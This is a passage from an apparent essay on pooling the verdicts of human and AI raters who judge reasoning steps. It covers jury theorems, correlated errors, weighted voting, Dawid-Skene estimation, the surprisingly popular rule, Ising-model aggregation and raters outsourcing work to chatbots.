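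0.8 × P + 0.2 × (1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.6 × P.

As the panel grows, P rises to 1 and the total rises to 0.8. Every pair of values 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε works the same way, provided the higher value is at least as common as the lower.

The middle column of the table gives the results for this example, and the right-hand column gives the results if competence on misleading items is 0.3 instead of 0.2.

| Raters | Misleading items at 0.2 | Misleading items at 0.3 |
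|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| 13 | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| 51 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Limit | 80% | 80% |

When each rater has a 0.3 chance of being right on misleading items, majority accuracy rises above its large-panel limit, peaks at 13 raters, and then falls back toward that limit. Small panels get some misleading items right by chance, and larger panels get fewer of them right. At first the gains on ordinary items outweigh these losses, but 13 raters are already right on 99.3% of ordinary items, so adding more raters helps little. The "tendency to competence" condition fails here because competence is sometimes 0.3 but never 0.7.

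The drop is less than a percentage point here, but it can be much larger. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a case in which each rater has a 0.99 chance of being right on half the items and a 0.49 chance on the other half. A single rater is right 74% of the time. A majority of 101 raters is right about 71% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 63%, and the figure approaches 50% as the panel grows. A large panel can therefore be less accurate than any one of its members, even when their average accuracy is good.

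Tendency to competence is probably a reasonable premise for raters of reasoning when they judge an ordinary mix of arguments, since it only requires that easy items be more common than equally misleading ones. It is harder to accept if something, such as an automatic checker, has filtered the arguments beforehand, because the flawed ones that get through may be mostly the persuasive ones.

The theorem grew out of work by Krishna Ladha, who in 1993 replaced independence with the assumption that raters are interchangeable, so that swapping any two of them leaves every probability the same. This assumption suits a developer who has no information that distinguishes the raters. Ladha showed, under some further technical conditions, that a majority is more likely to be right than one person, but that its chance of being right does not approach certainty as raters are added, except in extreme cases.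 A theorem of Bruno de Finetti's implies that votes from an endless supply of interchangeable raters behave as if chance first picked a level of competence for the item and the raters then voted independently at that level. Dietrich and Spiekermann use this to derive a more general form of Ladha's result from their own theorem.

If majority accuracy has a ceiling, a developer may gain more by raising it than by hiring more raters. Suppose clearer instructions turn half of the misleading items in the running example into ordinary ones. A majority of three raters is then right 81.7% of the time, which no number of raters could reach under the old instructions.

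Discussion among raters might have the same effect. Under Condorcet's premises it looks dangerous, because it makes people's errors less independent. In the competence-sensitive theorem, *x* includes discussion as another common cause, so its effect depends on whether it makes raters more competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect that it usually does, though they admit that groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

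### How many votes a correlated panel is worth

The share of raters who are right also shows the effect of common causes. Score each rater 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If each is right with probability *p*, each score has variance p(1 − p). Let *r* be the error correlation between any two raters, which makes the covariance of their scores r × p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For *n* raters there are *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing the sum of the scores by *n* gives the share who are right, and it divides the variance by n². The variance of the share is therefore

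(n × p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) × r × p(1 − p)) / n² = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent raters, *r* is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks to zero as the panel grows. If *r* is positive and stays the same, the variance never falls below r × p(1 − p).

The effective number of votes is the number of independent raters whose share would vary equally. To find it, set the variance above equal to p(1 − p)/m and solve for *m*:

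m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/r. If *r* is 0.1, no panel is ever worth more than ten independent votes.

In the running example, raters are independent once the kind of item is fixed, so the covariance between two of them is the variance of competence across items, 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.0576. Dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176 gives an *r* of about 0.26. Three raters are then equivalent to 2.0 independent votes and eleven to 3.0, with a ceiling of about 3.8 however many raters are added. This ceiling fits the 80% limit quite well, since a majority of three independent raters with competence 0.68 would be right 76% of the time and a majority of five 81%.

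The fit is partly coincidence, though. The effective number depends on how much competence varies between items, whether or not it ever drops below 1/2. In Sasahara and colleagues' mixed set of questions, competence is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half. The ceiling is 5.8 votes, yet a large enough panel is almost certain to be right on any question. If competence is instead 0.99 on one half and 0.49 on the other, the ceiling is 3.1 votes, and large panels are right less often than a single rater. A low effective number means that a panel carries much less information than its size suggests. To predict how often the majority will be right, a developer also needs to know how many items are misleading.

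### Shared errors in average grades

Averages have a ceiling for the same reason. Write a rater's grade as the correct grade plus two errors: *b*, which all raters make on that item, and *e*, which is the rater's own. If *b* and *e* are unrelated and each averages zero across items, with variances B and E, the expected squared error of the mean of *n* grades is

B + E/n.

Suppose the shared error *b* has a standard deviation of 1 point and each rater's own error *e* has one of 2 points. A single grade is then typically off by √5, or about 2.2 points. The mean of four grades is typically off by 1.4 points and the mean of a hundred by 1.02, and no panel gets below 1 point. The correlation between two raters' errors is B/(B + E) = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so a panel of any size is no more accurate than five raters with the same individual accuracy and independent errors.

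How much harm a shared bias does depends on its form. If raters are a point too generous on every item, the developer can detect this using test items with known grades and subtract the point. An error that varies from item to item is harder to correct. For example, if raters overrate well-written arguments, a reward model fitted to their grades will learn to overrate them too.

### When unanimity is a warning

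Under Condorcet's premises, a wider margin is always stronger evidence, but this can stop being true when votes have common causes. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this for police line-ups. The paper uses estimates from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It then assumes that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that a witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

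If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. The probability then falls as more witnesses agree, to about 59% with ten. Ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times in a fair line-up, but about a third of the time in a biased one. Agreement among all ten therefore suggests a biased line-up, where the identifications are no evidence of guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks when five witnesses agree.

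Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law. A court of 23 judges tried most capital cases, and if all of them found the defendant guilty, the defendant went free. The Talmud explains that the court had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also makes statistical sense, although they concede that judges who confer are not independent even in a fair trial.

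The same calculation works for a panel of eleven raters. Suppose half of all steps are sound, and raters normally approve a sound step with probability 0.8 and a flawed one with probability 0.2. On 1% of steps, some feature of the wording leads each rater to approve with probability 0.95 whether or not the step is sound. After a 9–2 vote to approve, the step is sound with probability 0.997. After an 11–0 vote, the probability is 0.94. With 21 raters, the probability after a unanimous vote to approve is 0.79.

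Unanimity is suspicious only when raters normally disagree a lot. If the raters in this example judged ordinary steps correctly 99% of the time, all eleven would usually agree anyway, and a step approved 11–0 would be sound with probability 0.994. The result also depends on assuming that raters lose all ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones when something misleads them. Gunn and colleagues find that if raters keep a little of that ability, confidence falls at first and then recovers as more verdicts agree.

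Their last example is about repeating a single test, much as a developer might ask one AI model for its verdict many times. A common computer test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a non-prime with probability at most 1/4 per run, so *k* runs should all do so with probability at most 4^−k. But a memory error could damage the program so that it accepts everything. If that has happened with probability *f*, the chance of a wrong acceptance can be as high as

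4^−k × (1 − f) + f,

which never drops below *f*, however often one repeats the test. A consistent misreading by an AI model sets a floor of the same kind.

### What defenders of large groups reply

Defenders of large groups can accept most of this and still recommend voting, as Dietrich and Spiekermann do. They hold that growing reliability is enough to support majority rule, and that the claim of infallibility only brought jury theorems into disrepute. In *An epistemic theory of democracy* (2018), Goodin and Spiekermann proposed interpretations of independence and competence that make jury theorems more widely applicable, then asked which political institutions best exploit a group's tendency to find the truth.

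This gives developers a good reason to use panels, but a weaker reason to use very large ones. In the running example, eleven raters raise accuracy from 68% to 79%, and adding any number of further raters would raise it by less than one more percentage point.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, goes further and defends the claim that large groups approach certainty. He shows that this can happen even when voters are strongly correlated with some others, as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows and their expected votes point to the right answer. The variance formula above makes this plausible, because it implies a ceiling only if *r* stays the same while *n* grows.

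Suppose raters work in teams of ten, with an error correlation of 0.5 inside each team and none between teams. The effective number of votes is then n/5.5, where n is the number of raters. So 1,100 raters are equivalent to 200 independent ones, and the effective number keeps growing as more teams are added. Pivato proves that correlations that spread through a social network can also meet the condition if the network is not too richly connected.

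A large panel can also be right when some of its raters copy a leader who is wrong. Suppose each rater copies the leader's verdict with probability *f* and otherwise judges independently with competence *p*. When the leader is wrong, a share (1 − *f*)*p* of the others will still be right on average, which is a majority if *f* is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For raters with a competence of 0.8, the limit is 37.5%. If they copy more often than that, a large panel is wrong whenever the leader is.

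The disagreement between Pivato and the sceptics is about whether common causes affect all of the raters or only some. A misleading phrase in the item affects all of them. In the running example, the covariance between any two raters is 0.0576 however many raters there are, so Pivato's condition fails.

A large crowd's accuracy could still approach 100% if different phrases misled different people. Suppose there are three pools of raters, each misled by a different fifth of the items, with no overlap. Each rater has a 0.8 chance of being right on an ordinary item and a 0.2 chance on a misleading one. A panel from any one pool has a ceiling of 80%. A panel drawn equally from all three has an average competence of at least (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6 on every item, so its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. This is the best argument for mixing raters of different backgrounds, or AI models from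 different developers. The benefit in practice depends on how much their mistakes differ.

Dietrich and Spiekermann allow one possible exception, when every new voter brings new evidence. If many doctors each run a separate test on a patient, adding a doctor adds information. Even then, something about the patient's body could distort all the tests at once. Raters who only read the same argument add interpretations of it but no new evidence. They would be more like the doctors if one reworked the calculation, another looked for a counterexample and another ran a program to check the result.

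The ceiling also applies only to counting verdicts, and raters can give reasons as well. Yang and colleagues looked at grade-school maths problems on which most of a group of AI agents gave a wrong answer but at least one was right. A majority vote gets all of these wrong by definition. A separate model that compared the agents' reasoning where it diverged picked the right answer in 65% of cases.

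## The case for weighing raters

A majority vote gives a careful expert and a hurried beginner the same influence. Supporters of weighted voting think this is the flaw in pooled approval, because a simple count discards information in the verdicts. They propose using a statistical model of the raters to estimate how much weight each verdict should get and, in newer versions, which raters tend to err together.

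### The best weights for independent raters

Suppose one rater is right with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.6, all independently. A simple majority vote among them is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the best rater alone.

To find the best rule, assume that a step is as likely to be sound as flawed before anyone votes, and that each rater is equally good at recognising both. Approval from a rater with competence *p* multiplies the odds that the step is sound by p/(1 − p), and rejection divides them by the same number. For independent raters these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The more probable verdict is therefore the one with the greater total weight, where each rater's weight is

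w = log(p / (1 − p)).

This weighted vote always chooses the more probable verdict, so no rule can beat it. The economists Nitzan and Paroush published the result in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman worked out many of its consequences in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984).

In natural logarithms, the rater with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and the two with an accuracy of 0.6 have 0.41 each. The two weaker raters can't outvote the strong one, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. It would take six raters at 0.6, all in agreement, to overrule the rater at 0.9.

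Weaker raters can still help if their votes count for less. Shapley and Grofman consider two raters who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the stronger raters alone, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the two stronger raters decide the outcome when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

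With correct weights, adding weaker raters can no longer make a panel less accurate. If two raters with an accuracy of 0.55 join three with an accuracy of 0.8, each new rater has a weight of 0.20 and each original rater has a weight of 1.39, so the new raters never change the result. A rater at exactly 1/2 gets zero weight, and one below 1/2 gets a negative weight, so their approval counts as evidence against the step.

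If sound steps are more common than flawed ones, the developer adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the total for soundness. The severity of each kind of mistake can also shift the threshold. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) derives the best rule from both the raters' competence and the decision maker's preferences. If approving a flawed step is four times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the developer should approve only when the odds of soundness exceed 4 to 1.

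Many raters are better at recognising sound steps than flawed ones, and a single competence figure does not show this. Suppose a lenient rater approves 95% of sound steps but also 60% of flawed ones. Approval from this rater multiplies the odds that a step is sound by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Rejection divides those odds by 0.40/0.05, or 8, so an objection from a rater who rarely objects should carry a lot of weight.

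Weighting raters requires knowing how competent each one is, which a developer can estimate using test items with known answers. Small tests give rough estimates. If a rater gets 24 of 30 questions right, their true competence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95, which corresponds to weights from 0.6 to 2.9. A perfect score would imply an infinite weight, so the developer has to pull extreme estimates back towards the middle.

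Rough weights are often good enough, though. In the example with five raters, Shapley and Grofman show that very different sets of weights produce the same decisions, because the decisions depend only on which groups of raters can outvote which others.

Dropping the weakest raters does not always help either. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared full panels of AI judges with panels of only the most accurate ones, using a set of items with known answers to adjust the pooled scores. The full panel can do better when the goal is well-calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the items scored at 0.7 are correct.

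### Estimating competence without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates from their verdicts alone. In their model, every item has a hidden true label, and every rater has a fixed probability of giving each verdict for each true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the model's two main assumptions, that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

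For steps that are either sound or flawed, the method works as follows:

1. Guess each step's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key, and work out how often each rater approves sound steps and rejects flawed ones. Also note what share of steps is sound.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each step is sound, as in the weighted vote above.
4. Go back to stage 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, so that a step with a 64% chance of being sound counts as 0.64 of a sound step and 0.36 of a flawed one. Stop when the estimates hardly change.

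Statisticians call this kind of loop expectation-maximisation. The table shows a made-up example with three raters and 20 steps.

| Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Steps | Majority label | Probability sound after one round | After the estimates settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | approve | 5 | sound | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| approve | approve | reject | 2 | sound | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| approve | reject | approve | 2 | sound | 0.90 | 0.95 |
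| reject | approve | approve | 1 | sound | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| approve | reject | reject | 1 | flawed | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| reject | approve | reject | 2 | flawed | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| reject | reject | approve | 2 | flawed | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| reject | reject | reject | 5 | flawed | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The majority labels ten steps sound and ten flawed. Judged by those labels, A is right on nine steps in each group of ten, and B and C are each right on eight, so their odds of being right are 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 4 to 1. A rejects one step that B and C approve. The odds that this step is sound are 4 × 4 / 9, which gives a probability of 0.64.

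That leaves the majority label in place but makes it less certain. In the next round, B and C get less credit for approving this step, so their estimated competence falls. The probability that the step is correct drops to 0.55, then 0.51, then 0.48, and settles at 0.28. By then the method estimates that A is right 95% of the time and B and C 72%, and it adopts A's label on both steps where A was outvoted.

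A developer can then reuse the estimates on new items. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that a fitted Dawid-Skene model is a weighted voting rule that can score a new item from a few verdicts.

### What agreement can and can't reveal

It may seem odd that one can grade raters without knowing any answers. The information comes from how often each pair agrees. If raters *i* and *j* are independent given the true label, and each is equally good at recognising sound and flawed steps, then

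2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1).

In the table, A agrees with B on 14 of the 20 steps and with C on 14, but B and C agree on only 12. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying the two equations that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2p_A − 1)² = 0.8, so p_A is about 0.95. A's estimate is high because B and C each agree with A more often than with each other.

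However, squaring leaves two solutions. The same agreement rates would arise if A were right only 5% of the time and B and C 28%. The method can't distinguish a competent panel from its mirror image by agreement alone, so it has to assume that raters are right more often than not overall. Condorcet's theorem also leaves this assumption unproven, and better statistics don't remove the need for it.

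Two raters have only one agreement rate but two unknown competences, so their verdicts alone can't determine either competence. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI classifiers. It started the estimates from 400 human labels and assumed that the classifiers were usually right.

A more serious problem arises when some raters share their errors. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are two copies of one AI model that is right 60% of the time. B and C always agree, and each agrees with A on 58% of steps. Putting these rates into the equations gives B and C a competence of 1 and A a competence of 0.58, barely better than chance, even though A is the most accurate of the three.

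A simple majority would also follow B and C here and would be right just as rarely. But it would not produce an estimate that B and C are infallible, and such an estimate might lead a developer to dismiss A.

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends the independence assumption on the grounds that crowd workers usually don't know each other and work far apart, so they don't influence one another. This doesn't establish independence, because common causes can still make their errors coincide.

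A developer who knows which raters form a bloc can make a simple correction. Shapley and Grofman suggest finding the best rule within each bloc, treating the bloc as a single voter with its own competence, and then applying the usual weights. They expect this to work well even if the blocs are slightly correlated. In the example, B and C become one voter with competence 0.6, A outweighs them, and accuracy rises from 60% to 90%.

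When raters depend on each other, the best rule may not be a weighted vote. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters. Two are independently right with probability 0.9, and the third is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one that is. So a unanimous verdict must be wrong. Majority rule is right 81% of the time, and reversing unanimous verdicts raises that to 82%.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

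Even perfect weights don't help on an item where most of the good raters are wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a way to recover the truth in such cases. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

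The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because the city is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect to be outnumbered. Yes therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, and the rule picks no, which is correct.

Prelec and colleagues justify the rule with a model of two possible worlds. In their version of the Philadelphia question, 95% of people vote yes in the world where the city is the capital, and 67% vote yes in the world where it isn't. Everyone knows these two figures but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between the two. Yes voters predict 86% and no voters 71%, for an average of 81%. The actual figure is 67%, so no gets more votes than predicted. In this model, predictions always lie between the two worlds' vote shares,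 and each answer is more popular in the world where it is correct.

Asking people how confident they are wouldn't replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct a second question with the same split of votes and the same confidence on each side, but the correct answer is yes. Only the predictions differ, averaging 42% yes, well below the actual 67%.

For the rule to overturn a wrong majority, the informed minority must realise that many others will miss the right answer. Suppose 60% of raters approve a flawed step and expect 90% of others to do the same. If the other 40% think the flaw is so obvious that nobody will approve, the average predicted approval is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Actual approval is higher, at 60%, so the rule wrongly approves the step. If that 40% instead expect half of the others to approve, the average prediction rises to 74% and the rule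 rejects the step.

A mathematician who spots a hidden division by zero will often know it is a common trap, but someone who notices a slip in arithmetic may assume everyone else saw it too. The rule could also fail if a minority of pedants object to sound steps and know that most people don't share their standards. Human raters might behave like this, though Prelec and colleagues' ideal voters wouldn't.

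The experiments covered 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified, and artworks that people priced. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split almost evenly, so the rule could seldom change the result.

The art prices are a particularly clear example of the error that the surprisingly popular rule corrects. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each of them leans towards a low price, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once per person. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

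Prelec explains in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that the method treats a crowd as people who hold different evidence, some of it widely known and some known only to small groups. Spotting a subtle flaw in an argument fits that description well, though none of the experiments asked people to judge reasoning. Raters could also submit false predictions to help an answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues would discourage this by paying raters for honesty.

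### Using agreement among AI models

AI raters can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so a developer can measure how one model's answers predict another's instead of asking each model to predict the others' answers. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) use this information in two rules for combining answers. They assume that models err independently given the correct answer and do no worse than random guessing. They also shuffle the options so that each wrong one is equally likely to appear in any position.

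Their "Optimal Weight" rule extends the logarithmic weights to *K* options. A model with accuracy *x* gets the weight

log((K − 1)x / (1 − x)),

which is positive for any model that beats random guessing. With four options, a model that is right 40% of the time still gets a weight of 0.69. To estimate the accuracies without an answer key, Ai and colleagues either look for the values that best reproduce the observed agreement between models, or grade the models against the output of their other rule.

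That other rule is "Inverse Surprising Popularity". With two options, a little algebra reduces it to a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is

1 + the average, over the other raters, of (2 × agreement rate − 1).

The inverse rule gives more weight to raters who often agree with the others. The surprisingly popular rule, when it takes its predictions from the same agreement rates, gives those raters less weight because it has a minus sign where the inverse rule has a plus. Under Ai and colleagues' assumptions, this is a mistake because agreement is a sign of accuracy. In their example, two raters are always right and two guess at random. The inverse rule is always right, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 7/8 of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule is right 3/4 of the time.

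This doesn't refute Prelec and colleagues, because Ai and colleagues' assumptions exclude the cases that the original rule was designed for, in which most raters are misled and the dissenters know it. Ai and colleagues' rule has the opposite weakness. In the example with two copies of one model, it would give each copy a weight of 1.58 and the much better rater A only 1.16.

In tests with four models from 2024, Optimal Weight with estimated accuracies did modestly better than a majority vote. It raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on choosing the better of two AI responses, and from 89.3% to 90.4% on multiple-choice exam questions. The best single model scored 91.0% on the exam questions, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was. The gain was larger on the exam questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, though Optimal Weight still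 got most of these wrong. It was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for a majority vote.

### Modelling shared errors directly

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the assumption that raters err independently given the truth. They borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Write v_j = 1 if rater *j* approves and 0 otherwise. For each true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

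exp(Σ h_j v_j + Σ W_jk v_j v_k),

where the second sum runs over pairs of raters. The number h_j reflects how readily rater *j* approves, and W_jk is positive if *j* and *k* approve together more often than their separate habits would imply.

If the pair terms are the same for sound and flawed steps, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the overlap between raters. If the terms differ, which raters agree with each other is also evidence of whether a step is sound.

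Suppose B and C each approve a sound step with probability 0.7, independently. They always vote alike on flawed steps, approving them with probability 0.4. A is independent of both and right with probability 0.7. If A rejects a step and the other two approve it, a formula that assumes independence gives a 57% chance that the step is sound. The correct figure is 34%, because B and C both approve 40% of flawed steps, almost as many as the 49% of sound steps. If B and C disagree, the step must be sound, since they never disagree about flawed ones.

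Balasubramanian and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the independence formula assigns a 97% probability to a label whose true probability is 4%. The example is rather contrived, however, since two of its three judges usually vote for the wrong label.

They also prove that a rule that assumes judges vote independently can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges vote, even though every judge is better than chance and the best rule's error rate falls to zero. This happens if judges agree with each other much more strongly on items with one true label than on items with the other. The best rule can then infer the label from how strongly they agree, even when most of them are wrong. So part of the limit on a large crowd's accuracy comes from how its votes are combined. But a better rule helps only if misled panels vote in a recognisable pattern. If a persuasive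 flawed step gets the same votes as a sound one, no rule can tell them apart from the votes.

The model needs no answer key and uses a loop like Dawid and Skene's. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it with ten AI judges on three tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is factually correct.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same pair terms for both labels | Separate pair terms |
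|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains are much larger than Ai and colleagues' and suggest that shared errors were a big part of the problem. On toxicity, weighting the judges without modelling their shared errors did not help. The "correct" toxicity label was whatever at least half of the human annotators had chosen, so the toxicity results measure agreement with another vote. The simpler Ising model did about as well as the more complex one on checking summaries, the task closest to judging soundness. Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned any free settings by hand for the best performance, which may be hard to do without some known answers.

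Other researchers model the causes of shared errors. *From Many Voices to One* tries to separate an answer's true quality from features, such as length, that can sway many AI judges at once.

### What the methods need

All these methods need more than one item's verdicts, and the extra data are not always available.

| Method | What it needs beyond a simple count |
|---|---|
| Optimal weights | Each rater's competence, usually from items with known answers |
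| Dawid-Skene | Many items labelled by the same raters, with at least three raters overlapping |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Each rater's prediction of how others will vote |
| Ai and colleagues' rules | Agreement rates for every pair of raters, from many shared items |
| Ising models | Enough shared items to estimate how every pair of raters depends on each other |

The surprisingly popular rule is the only one that can work on a single item with no record of its raters. The others can require a lot of data. With ten raters and separate pair terms for sound and flawed steps, an Ising model has 111 numbers to estimate, while Dawid-Skene has 21. Balasubramanian and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task.

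The early datasets of human step labels mostly lack the necessary overlap between raters, so Dawid and Skene's method would have had little usable data. However, Lightman and colleagues could have used their screening questions to weight raters as well as to admit them.

It is easy to have AI raters judge the same items, because a developer can run every model on every item. But weighting methods have failed in some tests on AI panels with correlated errors. A few hundred items with trustworthy labels would let a developer check whether the raters that agree most with the others are also the most accurate.

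## The case for looking first at raters' incentives

Weighting methods estimate how accurate raters are but take that accuracy as given. Incentive theorists look first at what that accuracy depends on. They hold that a verdict is evidence only if the rater examined the item and reported what they found, and that raters can have reasons to do neither.

### Careless raters

Suppose 40% of raters don't examine the steps they judge, while the other 60% do and are right with probability 0.7. The damage depends on how the careless raters answer. If they answer at random, each verdict is right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, on sound and flawed steps alike. Condorcet's theorem still applies, and a majority of 101 raters is right about 99% of the time. The developer wastes money on the careless raters but can make up for them by hiring more raters.

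Approving everything is probably a more common habit than answering at random, because most steps are sound and an approval rarely needs explaining. If the careless raters do this, a sound step gets approval from 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% of raters and a flawed one from 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%. Since only 42% reject a flawed step, a larger panel is more likely to approve it by majority. If half of all steps are flawed, the average rater is still right 62% of the time, the same as if the careless raters answered at random, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would not notice the difference.

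The votes still contain the information, because 58% approval is different from 82%. The developer can recover it by raising the threshold from a simple majority to about 70% approval, halfway between the two.

| Panel and rule | Flawed steps approved | Sound steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| 11 raters, simple majority | 71% | 99% |
| 11 raters, at least 8 approvals | 25% | 88% |
| 101 raters, simple majority | 95% | over 99.9% |
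| 101 raters, at least 71 approvals | about 1% | over 99% |

The right bar depends on how many raters are careless. If a share *c* of raters approve by default and the rest are equally accurate on sound and flawed steps, the halfway point between the approval rates for sound and flawed steps is (1 + *c*)/2. With 60% careless, a flawed step gets 72% approval, and a large panel with a 70% bar would let most flaws through. With no careless raters, a sound step gets only 70% approval, and the same bar would reject about half of the sound steps. A developer therefore needs to measure the approval rates on items with known answers, or estimate them from the verdicts as Dawid and Skene did.

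Raters who approve by default are in effect copying a leader who approves everything, so the limit for raters who copy a mistaken leader applies to them too. If careful raters have an accuracy of 0.7, a large panel's simple majority starts approving flawed steps once more than about 29% of raters approve by default.

### How often raters hand the work to a chatbot

Raters can now avoid looking for themselves by pasting the task into a chatbot. Published estimates of how often online workers do this range from 0% to 35%, but they rely on workers' own reports or on unreliable detection tools. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed it directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on the research platform Prolific with the workers' records of 712,930 submissions.

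ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A developer who could identify them could remove most of those submissions.

The current safeguards are unlikely to catch AI-assisted submissions. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the form that most verdicts on reasoning take. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment. Where the instructions had visibly prohibited AI, they approved all 60 submissions that had a payment decision.

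The 1% figure is an average over all kinds of studies. The rate may be higher for checking long arguments, since Sehgal and colleagues found more assistance on longer and better-paid tasks. They may also have missed some assistance, because they saw only ChatGPT histories and about three-quarters of the workers said they used another AI service more than once a month. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably pushes the estimate up.

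The choice of platform seems to matter more than any of this. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Snow and colleagues had collected their labels in 2008. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers couldn't confirm their suspicions, but the gap is too large to ignore. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI was enough to bring suspected use down to zero.

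Fully automated respondents are a separate problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very little sign of AI agents on most platforms. On Mechanical Turk, however, 16% of the data appeared to be automated. Those answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so they probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than AI agents.

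A larger panel averages out the noise from scripts that click at random, but not the mistakes shared by raters who consult the same chatbot. If 40% of raters copy one chatbot's verdict and the rest judge for themselves with accuracy 0.7, then 82% of verdicts are right when the chatbot is right, but only 42% when it is wrong. A large panel's majority is then right exactly when the chatbot is, so paying for more raters doesn't make the majority more accurate than the chatbot.

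Requiring a larger majority doesn't help here. A sound step gets 82% approval if the chatbot approves it and 42% if it doesn't. For a flawed step, the figures are 58% and 18%, so no single cut-off separates the sound steps from the flawed ones. At the 1% rate on Prolific, such copying would hardly affect a vote, but at the rate Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, it could decide nearly every vote.

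### Raters who contradict themselves

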